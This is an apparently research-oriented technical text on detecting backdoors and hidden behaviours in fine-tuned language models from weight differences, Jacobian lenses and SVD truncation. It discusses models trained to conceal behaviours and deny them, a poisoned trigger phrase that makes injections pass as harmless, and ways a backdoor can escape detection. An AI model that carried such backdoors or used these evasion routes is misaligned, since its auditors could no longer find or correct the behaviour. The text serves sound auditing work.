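The effect of a change in score also depends on the starting score, because the model converts scores into shares of attention. In the earlier example with ten ordinary tokens, raising the trigger's score from 0 to 1 increases its share from 9% to 21%, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases the share only from 94% to 98%.

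Many models also have gated units in the MLP, including Qwen3.5. One reader computes a gate, another computes a value, and the unit multiplies the two. Let a be the gate, after its nonlinear function, and b the value. With changes to both, the output is

(a + Δa)(b + Δb) = ab + bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the unit outputs 0.02 and is nearly inactive. Raising a by 1 increases the output by 0.2, and raising b by 1 increases it by 0.1. Raising both increases it by 1.3, because the product of the two changes contributes 1. Any analysis that examined the two readers separately and added the results would miss most of the effect.

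### When adding up the separate effects is enough

For the model as a whole, a Taylor expansion separates the effects that add up from those that don't. Let f(x; θ) be some output of the base model on a text x, such as the logit of "whale", and let θ be the list of all its weights. If fine-tuning changes weight i by Δθ_i, then, where the function is smooth enough,

f(x; θ + Δθ) = f(x; θ) + Σ_i (∂f/∂θ_i) Δθ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j (∂²f/∂θ_i∂θ_j) Δθ_i Δθ_j + …

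The first sum, the first-order term, multiplies each weight change by the output's sensitivity to that weight in the base model and adds up the results. The second sum covers pairs of weight changes, and further sums cover groups of three or more. Computing even the first-order term requires more than ΔW, because the sensitivities depend on the base model and on the text x. A large weight change does nothing on a text where the output is insensitive to it.

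The first-order term suffices when the sensitivities stay nearly constant as the weights move from their old to their new values. In the gated unit, when both changes are 0.01, the separate effects add up to 0.003 and the product of the changes contributes only 0.0001, so adding the separate effects gives almost the right answer. When both changes are 1, leaving out the product gives 0.3 instead of 1.3.

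Higher-order terms do not always help, as the threshold unit shows. At an input of −1, the unit's output is flat, so every derivative is zero and the expansion predicts no change at any order. The true output with both changes is 0.2. The expansion fails here because derivatives at the base model contain no information about the output beyond the threshold.

Even without nonlinear operations, passing through several layers multiplies their weight changes together. Expanding the product of ten changed matrices gives 1,023 terms that contain at least one change, and only ten of them contain exactly one. The others may be negligible if every change is small, but their number grows quickly with depth.

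An analyst can test the approximation on a particular text by adding half the weight difference to the base model. If the first-order term dominates, the logit should move about half as far as with the full difference. If products of two changes dominate, it should move about a quarter as far. The test should use logits rather than generated text, because choosing the next token is itself a kind of threshold.

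This also limits what Khilar's resets can show about linearity. Removing a backdoor required resetting many layers. This could be because the layers interact, or because their effects add up to far more than the behaviour requires, so it survives losing a few of them. For example, if eight groups of layers each add 2 to the logit and the behaviour requires 5, removing any one group still leaves 14. The measured success rates fit both explanations.

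### What later layers do with a direction

The logit lens ignores the later layers, which can amplify an output direction u_i, remove it or convert it into something else.

A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose a writer has learned to add a direction u of length one, and u decodes to "ship". A later block contains a unit that responds to u and adds w − u to the stream, where w decodes to "whale". After that block the stream contains

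u + (w − u) = w

The logit lens would list "ship" for the weight change, although the change makes the model more likely to write "whale". The base model may already have had the unit that converts "ship" into "whale", so no later weight difference would reveal the conversion either.

Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Belrose and colleagues showing that this is a practical problem. The statistics of the residual stream drift across layers, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

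### Deriving the Jacobian lens

One could run the rest of the model with and without u to see what it does there. The Jacobian lens replaces these runs with a matrix that approximates the later layers. Consider a single later block, which receives h and outputs h + B(h), where B stands for everything the block adds. If the input changes by a small amount εu, the output changes by approximately

ε(I + B′)u

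The identity matrix I leaves u unchanged, and B′ is the Jacobian of what the block adds. The entry of B′ in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. In the example above, B′ = (w − u)uᵀ, and applying I + B′ to u gives w.

With several blocks, the change passes through one after another, and the matrices multiply. From layer ℓ to the last layer L, the combined Jacobian at one token position is

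(I + B′_L) … (I + B′_{ℓ+1})

If all the B′ were zero, this product would be the identity and the readout would match the logit lens. In a real transformer, attention also carries the change to later token positions, so each pair of a starting position t and an equal or later position t′ has its own matrix ∂h_{L,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}.

Each of these matrices depends on the text, because the slopes B′ do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore average them over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining data:

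J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{L,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}

They average because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that particular prompt. The average is meant to keep the general tendency.

For a writer's weight change, the same matrix gives J_ℓ u_i, the direction that u_i becomes at the last layer on average. Combining this with the singular value decomposition gives an approximate effect on the final residual stream:

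J_ℓ ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) J_ℓ u_i

Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the lens to the individual directions u_i, so they need no hidden values m. They sum the effects over later positions instead of averaging them as the formula does, and they skip the first 16 positions of each passage because the statistics there are atypical. Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per passage and one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream. After that, decoding a direction takes a single matrix product.

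The lens always comes from the base model, so it describes the base model's later layers. If fine-tuning changed those layers, the average Jacobian of the fine-tuned model is J_ℓ + ΔJ, and the direction becomes J_ℓ u_i + ΔJ u_i. The second term is again an interaction between two weight changes, and it could be large if later layers have learned to respond to u_i.

### The J++-lens

The J-lens gives all starting positions equal weight, although some of them have noisy Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement that sorts the positions before averaging. It groups the activations of each layer into clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. A weighted sum combines these into one matrix:

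J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ w_i J_{ℓ,i}

The lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used had eight clusters per layer. The cluster weights come from small reasoning tasks with a known intermediate step. If the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" before the model answers. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the weights mostly serve to discard such clusters. Spurious tokens are also filtered out of the readout.

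The other part of the refinement changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model. It comes from *R-lens*, a blog post that addresses the J-lens's noisy readouts in early layers. The post suggests that this noise may come from errors that build up as the calculation moves back from the last layer. Its remedy is layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses simplified rules at some nonlinear operations. One rule treats the divisor in the normalisation step as a constant, and another replaces the nonlinear function in the gate with a fixed multiplier.

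A third rule applies to the product in a gated unit. If a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each factor by the output's derivative with respect to that factor gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the gate and 3 × 2 = 6 for the value, for a total of 12, twice the output. The rule assigns half of the output, 3, to each factor, so the total is 6.

These rules sometimes recover information that the J-lens misses. On the token "Verona", *R-lens* reports "Italy" in first place around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th place. The smallest models tested did not show this advantage. For weight differences, the J++-lens gave better combined rankings than the logit lens in all the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues.

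J_ℓ is an average derivative, so it predicts the average effect of a sufficiently small change. J_ℓ⁺⁺ uses fitted weights and altered derivative rules, so it cannot be interpreted this way. It decodes well on tasks with known answers, but good readouts are not evidence that the model would respond to u_i exactly as J_ℓ⁺⁺ predicts.

### What an average over text leaves out

In the example with "ship" and "whale", suppose the converting unit is active on half of the texts. The average effect of u is then ½u + ½w, and the readout may list both words without showing that they belong to different texts. If the unit is active on only one text in a million, the average is almost exactly u, and "whale" disappears from the readout. Opposite effects can also cancel. If later layers turn u into w on half of the texts and into −w on the other half, the average is zero.

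The lens therefore shares a weakness with activation comparison, because J_ℓ depends on the text used to estimate it. If the later layers use u_i differently when a trigger is present, and that text doesn't contain the trigger, the average will miss that use. The trigger may still matter less than the behaviour, because if the later layers process "whale" in roughly the same way whatever prompted it, the average will decode it correctly.

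Nearby effects also dominate the average. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues, who found that the J-lens draws mostly on short distances and few positions. So a direction that influences an answer hundreds of tokens later may contribute little to the matrix.

The derivative is also limited because it describes small changes, and a backdoor can make large ones. When the threshold unit's input is −1, the derivative is zero, so the lens predicts no effect however much of u the writer adds. Averaging over more text may include inputs that activate the unit, but it cannot show where the threshold lies.

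Computing a Jacobian for a single input avoids the averaging. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses what it calls a detached Jacobian to decompose the next-token prediction of Llama 3.2 3B in this way. Doing the same for a triggered prompt could show what the later layers do with u_i on that prompt, but the auditor would need to have the prompt first.

### How linearly weight changes behave

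If weight changes acted linearly, an analyst could examine the singular directions of each matrix one at a time and add up the findings. Several experiments suggest that their effects are at least predictable. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2023) treated the full weight difference from a fine-tune as a vector. Adding this vector to the base model strengthened the trained ability, and subtracting it weakened it. Adding the sum of several such vectors could improve a model on several tasks at once.

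Zhong and Raghunathan mention two related results. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the strongest singular directions of the weight difference. Cao and colleagues transferred the weight difference from instruction training to another model with the same architecture, and that model gained the behaviour. This suggests that the effect of a weight difference can persist when the base weights are somewhat different.

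Small weight changes and a dominant first-order term may not fully explain all this. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested that explanation on models that match images with text, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). They linearised each model by replacing it with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights, then inserted the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning. The linearised models performed worse than the real ones, so the omitted higher-order terms had contributed to what the fine-tunes had learned.

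Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the success of task arithmetic to another property, which they call weight disentanglement: the weight change for one task affects the output on that task's inputs and leaves the output on other inputs nearly unchanged. This doesn't require linearity. Suppose one threshold unit matters only for task A and another only for task B, and both have an input of −1 in the base model. The weight change for A raises the first unit's input by 3, so its output is 2. Half of the weight change raises the input by 1.5, so the output is 0.5, a quarter of the full effect. The response is nonlinear, but adding the change for task B doesn't affect it. Linearity can still help. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linearised models directly, the weight changes became more disentangled and task arithmetic worked better.

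More recent work on contrastive weight steering supports the same conclusion. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of a trait, such as flattering the user, and another copy on examples of the opposite. It then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's and adds a multiple of the difference to a model from the same family. On tests of flattery that differed from the training examples, this changed the content of the answers more reliably than adding a fixed vector to the activations. It also made a model refuse harmful questions phrased as school mathematics, which activation steering with the same refusal data failed to do.

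One likely reason is that a fixed activation vector is the same for every input, while a weight change contributes ΔW h, which varies with the input. The developers suggest, as an intuition, that weight differences are small enough to behave almost linearly. Their tasks were simple, and they compared weight steering with only one kind of activation steering.

They also used the trait vectors to examine weights without running the model. The angle between an "evil" vector and the weight difference from a fine-tune mostly indicated whether the training data was a kind known to cause broad misbehaviour. This result is useful for weight comparison, but it requires only that similar training moves the weights in similar directions, so the model's response to those weights could still be nonlinear.

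All these experiments add, subtract or compare complete weight differences. An analyst who decodes the first four directions of one writer makes a stronger assumption, that parts of a single fine-tune have separate meanings. Disentanglement between tasks does not guarantee this. In the gated unit, a single fine-tune changes both the gate and the value, and most of the effect comes from the product of those changes, even if the fine-tune as a whole combines with others without interference.

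There is some evidence that individual flagged directions affect what later layers compute. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the component of the activations along a flagged direction before passing them to the next layer. In a model trained to suppress harmful content, this restored harmful answers on 82% of attempts, and in a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, it restored some of that knowledge. But the intervention removes the whole component, including anything the base model's own weights contributed along that direction.

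### Total effect and cause

When both models run on a text, the activation difference after a layer includes the local change, the inherited change and their interaction. It also includes the effects of every threshold crossed and every shift in attention up to that point. An analyst doesn't have to assume linearity or estimate an average Jacobian, because the models have already done the computation on that text. In the threshold example, δ after the unit is 0.2, which is the correct combined effect of two weight changes that each have no effect alone.

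But δ does not show which weight changes produced it. The same 0.2 could come from a single change of 1.2 in one earlier matrix. To look for the cause, an analyst can restore one matrix to its base value and rerun the fine-tuned model, as Khilar did with whole layers. With two changes of 0.6, restoring either matrix reduces the output from 0.2 to zero, so each change appears responsible for the entire effect. Inserting either change alone into the base model has no effect, so by that test neither appears responsible. Both results are correct, because the first test measures a change's effect when the other is present and the second measures it when the other is absent. Neither test divides the 0.2 between the two changes.

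Combining the two comparisons resolves part of this ambiguity for a single matrix. An analyst can take W and ΔW from the files and h and δ from the runs, then calculate ΔW h, Wδ and ΔWδ separately on a given text. If Wδ is the largest, the source lies in earlier layers, and the analyst has to repeat the calculation there. Working backwards this way accounts exactly for each matrix, but at every threshold, gate or attention step between matrices, the analyst must again decide how to divide a joint effect.

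## When a behaviour is spread over many small updates

An analyst can work backwards through particular matrices only after finding a sign of the behaviour in one of them. In a weight comparison, that sign usually comes from the strongest singular directions of ΔW. The methods described so far keep only four or 20 of these directions for each writer, although a full fine-tune can produce thousands. Such a short list is useful only if the behaviour accounts for one of the strongest directions in at least one matrix. But a behaviour can also consist of weak changes in many matrices that add up when the model runs.

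### How strong a change must be to stand out

Random matrix theory answers this question for an idealised case. Suppose fine-tuning changes a d × d writer in two ways, and the analyst can see only the sum of the two changes. The first adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation s to every entry, which represents all the training unrelated to the behaviour. The second adds θuvᵀ, which writes the output direction u with strength θ when the input matches the pattern v.

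Noise has singular directions too. When d is large, the largest singular value of the noise alone is close to 2s√d. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when a few changes are present as well. For a square matrix with this kind of noise, their result gives a threshold at

θ = s√d

If θ is below the threshold, the largest singular value of the sum stays close to 2s√d, and its output direction is nearly perpendicular to u. The strongest direction then gives no sign of the change. If θ is above the threshold, the largest singular value rises to θ + s²d/θ, and the squared cosine between its output direction and u is

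1 − s²d/θ²

Just above the threshold, the strongest direction is still mostly noise. The squared cosine is 0.36 at 1.25 times the threshold and 0.75 at twice the threshold.

For a matrix of width 4,096 with s = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0064, and the largest singular value of the noise is 0.0128. A change of strength 0.04 raises the largest singular value to 0.041, more than three times that of the noise, and the squared cosine with u is 0.97. The change stands out even though it contributes only about 1% of the sum of the squared entries, because the noise is spread over 4,096 directions.

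### The same change in 64 matrices

Now suppose that training divides this change equally among 64 matrices, keeping the sum of squared strengths the same. The change in each matrix then has a strength of 0.005 (since 64 × 0.005² = 0.04²), which is below the threshold of 0.0064.

| | All in one matrix | Divided among 64 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in each changed matrix | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Largest singular value in each changed matrix | 0.041 | 0.0128 |
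| Largest singular value with noise alone | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Total added along u | 0.04 | 0.32 |

An analyst who decoded the strongest directions of all 64 matrices would find only noise, although the combined effect is eight times as strong as before. The effect is larger because the outputs all point along u, so their lengths add up to 64 × 0.005 = 0.32. If they were perpendicular to each other, their sum would have a length of only 0.04.

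The activation difference δ after the last of these matrices contains the sum of all their contributions. Suppose the input to each matrix has length one and matches its pattern v exactly. The noise in each matrix then adds a vector of length about 0.0064 in a random direction. These 64 vectors mostly cancel, so their sum has a length of about 0.05. δ therefore contains 0.32 along u and only about 0.05 of noise. This calculation ignores interactions between layers and holds only for text that activates the patterns.

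Weights alone could also reveal this change if the analyst examined the matrices together rather than one at a time. All 64 matrices write to the same residual stream, so their weight differences can be placed side by side in one 4,096 × 262,144 matrix. Because the 64 weak changes share the output direction u, they combine into a single change of strength 0.04. By the formula for rectangular matrices, the threshold rises to only 0.018, and the squared cosine between the strongest output direction and u is 0.93. Combining the matrices would help less if each layer wrote the behaviour along a different direction and later layers converted it.

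### How real updates differ from the idealised case

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume the added changes are few and unrelated to the noise, and their formulas hold in the limit of very large matrices. In a real fine-tune, the rest of the update comes from the same training as the behaviour and has strong directions of its own. Judging by Khilar's clean fine-tunes, some of these directions probably reflect the base model more than the training data.

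These strong directions can push a behaviour off a short list even if there is hardly any noise. But a structured background can also make a weak change easier to find. If ordinary training uses only a few hundred directions, there is little outside them to obscure a weak change. The threshold depends on how the background's singular values are distributed, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give an extreme case in which it is zero. If the background is a random orthogonal matrix, all its singular values are 1, and any added change, however weak, raises the largest above 1.

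SVD may also mix two behaviours. If two changes have the same strength, the theorem guarantees only that the strongest output directions lie close to the plane containing both changes' output directions. Each singular direction, and therefore its token readout, could then mix the two changes.

Rounding is one source of noise that resembles the idealised kind. Many developers publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If updates are larger than this gap, rounding adds errors with a standard deviation of about 0.000035. In a matrix of width 4,096, these errors alone would put the threshold at about 0.002.

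LoRA updates are the furthest from the idealised case, because their rank is too low for a change to disappear among thousands of noise directions in a matrix. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 singular directions per matrix, or 3,136 across 196 matrices. An auditor could decode all of them, but would have difficulty recognising the important ones.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can test directly whether a behaviour is concentrated by keeping only the strongest component of each weight difference and checking whether the behaviour remains. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) uses this test as an auditing method called SVD rank truncation. The auditor replaces every weight difference ΔW with its largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, adds the result to the base model and questions the truncated model.

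The test models came from AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Its makers trained each model to have a behaviour and then to deny having it. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, others from chat transcripts demonstrating it. In one experiment, the truncated models answered 15 general questions about unusual habits, and an agent based on GPT-5 then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 85% to 98% of cases for the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts.

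One model was more positive towards researchers from a particular company. With its full adapter, it gave a general answer about sometimes hedging too much, but with the truncated adapter it said that it might be overly agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. This may be because the strongest direction contained the behaviour and the weaker ones contained the training to deny it. Training does not guarantee such a division, and no experiment has confirmed it.

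The adapters were indeed highly concentrated. One measure of this is the stable rank, the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = Σ σ_i² / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole update. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, it is 11/9, or about 1.2. Most of the matrices measured in one document-trained model had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The noise in the idealised example would have a stable rank of about 1,000. Adding the change of strength 0.04 would lower it only to about 100, so a direction can stand out clearly without accounting for most of the update.

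Document-trained adapters had lower stable ranks than transcript-trained ones, which may explain why truncation worked better on them. But before the models were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained ones confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. So removing the denial would have helped less with the transcript-trained models even if their updates had been just as concentrated.

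Each AuditBench model has only one hidden behaviour. Truncation did worse on a model that was trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and had an adapter with much higher stable ranks. The agent identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three with either two or three directions. With three directions, it also suspected that reward models were involved. It had only ten guesses, so it could have found at most ten biases, but one direction per matrix was evidently not enough.

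### Full fine-tunes

All the AuditBench models were fine-tuned with LoRA. For full fine-tunes, the best evidence of concentration comes from the backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. With four directions per writer and the J++-lens, the behaviour ranks were 20 or better in all five fully fine-tuned models. In the BadMagic pair, the plain logit lens gave similar results for both methods, with the best refusal word ranked 11th after full fine-tuning and 14th after LoRA.

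Khilar removed the five strongest singular directions from the weight difference in the three "Zenith protocol:" models, with mixed results for the readers. The token "protocol" fell from ranks 1, 3 and 5 to about 34,000, about 3,400 and 22, so most of its trace had been in those five directions. The token "ith", another piece of the same trigger, rose from ranks 5, 13 and 19 to 2, 8 and 2. Its trace must have been mostly in the weaker directions, so an auditor who kept only the five strongest would have discarded this clue.

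### Reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its own answers instead of imitating written examples. Studies seem to disagree about how concentrated RL updates are.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the strongest direction in each matrix dominates. It tests this by keeping only that direction and measuring how much of the improvement in reasoning remains. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports, citing existing work, that such a rank-one model reasons almost as well as the fully trained model, and that adding more directions changes little.

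Both papers rescale the remaining piece until it is as large as the original update, which makes this result weaker evidence of concentration. The rescaled piece is

‖ΔW‖ u₁v₁ᵀ

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the idealised example, rescaling would increase the strength of the direction from 0.041 to 0.41. A rank-one model that reasons well after such an increase shows that the direction is sufficient when amplified. It does not show that this direction produced most of the improvement at its original strength.

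Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared ten published models before and after RL, across seven training algorithms. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the parameters unchanged, counting two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written examples, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the four RL models whose ranks they report, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

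A matrix with few nonzero entries can have a high rank. For example, the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has one nonzero entry in each row, about 0.02% of its entries, but its rank is 4,096 and all its singular values are equal. A sparse weight update therefore may not be concentrated in a few singular directions.

A high rank does not mean that the update is evenly spread either, because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. The idealised difference with the strong change of 0.04 has full rank, and so does the noise alone. The two sets of findings are compatible if RL updates have one strong direction and thousands of weak ones in each matrix. Checking this would require the sizes of the singular values.

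The studies also agree that the updates reach nearly every part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in almost all layers and matrices, except for the normalisation parameters, which hardly changed. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on average as the originals, and all their parameters matched to within 0.0001. Updating those parameters was therefore enough, but they were spread across the whole network. A rank-one model also keeps a direction in every matrix. Neither result shows whether the direction that matters is strong enough to find in any single matrix.

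*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that the sparsity is partly an effect of rounding. RL makes many very small updates, and limited numerical precision hides them. For instance, an update of 0.00004 leaves a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 unchanged, because the next available number is 0.00012 away. Subtracting two published files cannot recover such an update, but the published model also runs without it.

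The paper also reports that RL updates avoid the strongest singular directions of the base matrix W, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. This is a reason to subtract W before applying SVD, but it doesn't show how concentrated ΔW is, because the directions are those of W. If the entries of W behaved like random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/64, a change would need a strength of 1 to stand out in the complete matrix, compared with 0.0064 after subtraction in the example above.

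### Detection in larger models

The fall in detection that Khilar cites, as models grow from 1.5 to seven billion parameters, comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. With a poisoned adapter, the model classifies any prompt containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

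Lelle's detector computes the standard deviation of the adapter's 196 update sizes, one for each matrix, and uses no singular directions. Its accuracy is given as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |
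| Average rise in the score from poisoning, in millionths | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters, in millionths | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In the larger model, the rise was about a quarter of the ordinary variation between clean adapters. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. Two adapters with the same number of poisoned examples but different seeds could differ by 6.4 millionths, while adapters with the same seed differed by at most 2.7 millionths, whatever the number of poisoned examples. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tested had an AUC above 0.70 at this model size.

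The comparison mixes the effect of model size with that of the number of poisoned examples. The 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while 15 of the 19 for the seven-billion-parameter model were trained on 15 or fewer. In the larger model's adapters trained on only three, the backdoor activated on just 6% of triggered prompts, so the detector had little to find. But the detector also failed on backdoors that worked. With 15 poisoned examples, the larger model's backdoor activated on 96% of triggered prompts, yet these adapters had the same average score as the clean ones.

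With only four clean adapters at each size, the AUC values are also uncertain. The results depend on the choice of base model as well as its size. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while four other statistics separated the six adapters perfectly. A single number for the whole adapter may miss information in its individual directions, so these results do not rule out finding a backdoor by decoding directions at seven billion parameters.

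Other detectors have done well at intermediate sizes, but under favourable conditions. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), for example, describes a test of the 20 spectral statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on adapters that changed only the four attention matrices of a single layer, so all of the behaviour had to be in those four matrices. Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

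Larger models may also need fewer poisoned examples. With five examples added to 546 clean ones, Lelle's backdoor worked on an average of 26% of triggered prompts in the larger model and on none in the smaller one. It became reliable at about 15 examples (2.7% of the training set) in the larger model, compared with 23 in the smaller one.

### A small poisoned share

In the models from Petrowitsch and colleagues' main comparison, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. They point out that a realistic attacker might poison only a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate part, and the backdoor could rank below them. They did not test how quickly their methods fail as the share of backdoor examples shrinks.

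This could happen because, under the outer-product formula, a subject with more examples usually adds more to ΔW. Suppose a legitimate fine-tune teaches ten unrelated subjects in equal amounts, each subject has its own direction, and the strength of each direction is proportional to its subject's share of the data.

| Share of backdoor examples | Share of each legitimate subject | Rank of the backdoor's direction |
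|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 1 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 11 |

An analyst who decoded four directions would find the backdoor only in the first case. Decoding 20 would be enough in both, provided the backdoor's direction stays above the noise. But if a share of 20% gives the backdoor a strength of 0.04, a share of 1% gives it only 0.002. With a noise threshold of 0.0064, the direction would be indistinguishable from noise once the share fell below 3.2%, and decoding a few more directions would no longer help.

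The strength of a behaviour's weight change is unlikely to be exactly proportional to its share of the training examples. Once the model predicts the common examples well, they produce only small updates, while rare examples that it still gets wrong produce large ones. A backdoor also has to change the output by a certain amount to work, however few examples taught it. If one matrix produces that whole change, its update can't be much weaker without breaking the backdoor, but if many matrices each produce part of it, each update can be below the detection threshold while the backdoor still works.

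In Lelle's measurements on the smaller model, the trace seemed to grow more slowly than the number of poisoned examples. The detector's score was 6.8 millionths above the clean average with 25 poisoned examples and 9.0 millionths above it with 50. But each figure comes from a single adapter, and an adapter with only five poisoned examples scored 5.8 millionths above the average even though its backdoor never worked. The choice of seed could easily explain such differences.

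Subtracting a clean fine-tune instead of the base model, as Khilar does, could remove some of the legitimate directions and let weaker ones rank higher. This works best if the clean fine-tune learned the same legitimate subjects, but an auditor without the training data may be unable to train one.

Activation comparison has a similar problem on generic text. There, δ would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the trace of the behaviour would weaken, as it did in the mixing experiment of Minder and colleagues. But on a prompt that contains the trigger, δ includes the full effect of a working backdoor, even if the backdoor examples were a tiny share of the training data.

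## Why the same behaviour can have different weights

A weight comparison subtracts the weights at matching positions in two models. But the order of the hidden units in a block is arbitrary, and so is the scale of some of them. Two models can therefore differ in almost every entry of a matrix and still compute the same function.

### Swapping two hidden units

Take a small network with an input vector x, two hidden units and one output. The units read the input through the weight vectors a and b and apply a nonlinear function r. The writer multiplies their values by 2 and 3:

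f(x) = 2 r(a · x) + 3 r(b · x)

If the two units swap places, the first uses b and has output weight 3, and the second uses a and has output weight 2. The sum is the same for every x, but the writer changes from (2, 3) to (3, 2), a difference of (1, −1). The reader changes by b − a for the first unit and a − b for the second. An analyst who attributed these differences to training would look for a change in behaviour that doesn't exist.

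Reordering can hide a real change in a large matrix. In the previous section's example, the entries of a writer of width 4,096 had a standard deviation of 1/64, and unrelated training changed them by about 0.0001, or 0.6%. If the hidden units are also shuffled, computing ΔW subtracts each column from an unrelated one, which makes ΔW about 1.4 times as large as W and more than 200 times its former size. If we treat this as random noise, a behaviour needs a strength of about 1.4 to stand out, compared with 0.0064 before, so the change of strength 0.04 would no longer stand out. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without altering its function, whale words no longer appeared near the top of even their best weight readout.

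### Rescaling and attention

If you multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, the two changes cancel and the function stays the same. An output weight of 2, for example, becomes 0.5, a difference of −1.5. Any positive factor works, so the weight difference ΔW can be arbitrarily large. In gated units, a factor can likewise be moved from the input weights that compute the value to the output weights.

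The attention score Qh · Kk allows the same kind of exchange. If Q and K were single numbers, 2 and 3 would give the same scores as 1 and 6, although the differences are −1 and 3. For matrices, any invertible matrix M can take the place of this factor:

(MQh) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀKk) = Qh · Kk

The value matrix V and the part of the output matrix that belongs to the same attention head, O, also act only through their product when nothing comes between them:

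(OM⁻¹)(MV) = OV

In a head of width 128, M has 16,384 entries. Many models allow less freedom than this because they rotate queries and keys to represent word order, or place a normalisation or a gate between the matrices.

An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by subtracting the products QᵀK and OV instead of the separate matrices, but the result may still be hard to read. Khilar searched for triggers using the change in the query–key product and reports that the search did not work on the models in that study.

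The residual stream has a symmetry too, and it affects activation comparison. A model can use Rh instead of h throughout, where R is a rotation, and still produce the same outputs. This requires normalisation that treats every coordinate alike, and matching changes to the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the weights that read from and write to the stream. The activation difference δ between the two models is then Rh − h, which can be large on every text. Reordering hidden units leaves δ unchanged, because each block still adds the same vector to the stream.

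### Size and effect

A small weight difference can also change behaviour a lot if it points in the right direction. To first order, a weight difference Δθ changes a logit by g · Δθ, where g is the logit's gradient with respect to the weights. In a model with N weights, a random Δθ typically changes the logit by 1/√N as much as a Δθ of the same length that points along g. With four billion weights, the Δθ along g has about 63,000 times the effect of a typical random one.

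In eight of Khilar's backdoored models, training had left a block of early layers unchanged. Khilar added random noise to this block, scaled to the size of a real update, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. Khilar also tried several rules for choosing which layers to scan by the size of their weight changes. Attacks that took little compute defeated all of them, because an attacker can alter the size of a change without weakening the backdoor.

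### Why ordinary fine-tunes stay matched

These symmetries matter less for an ordinary fine-tune, which starts from the base model and changes it in small steps. To exchange two hidden units, training would have to move each one's weights to the other's values. This would leave the loss unchanged, so nothing in training favours the exchange. Unit 500 in the fine-tuned model is therefore usually a slightly altered version of unit 500 in the base model.

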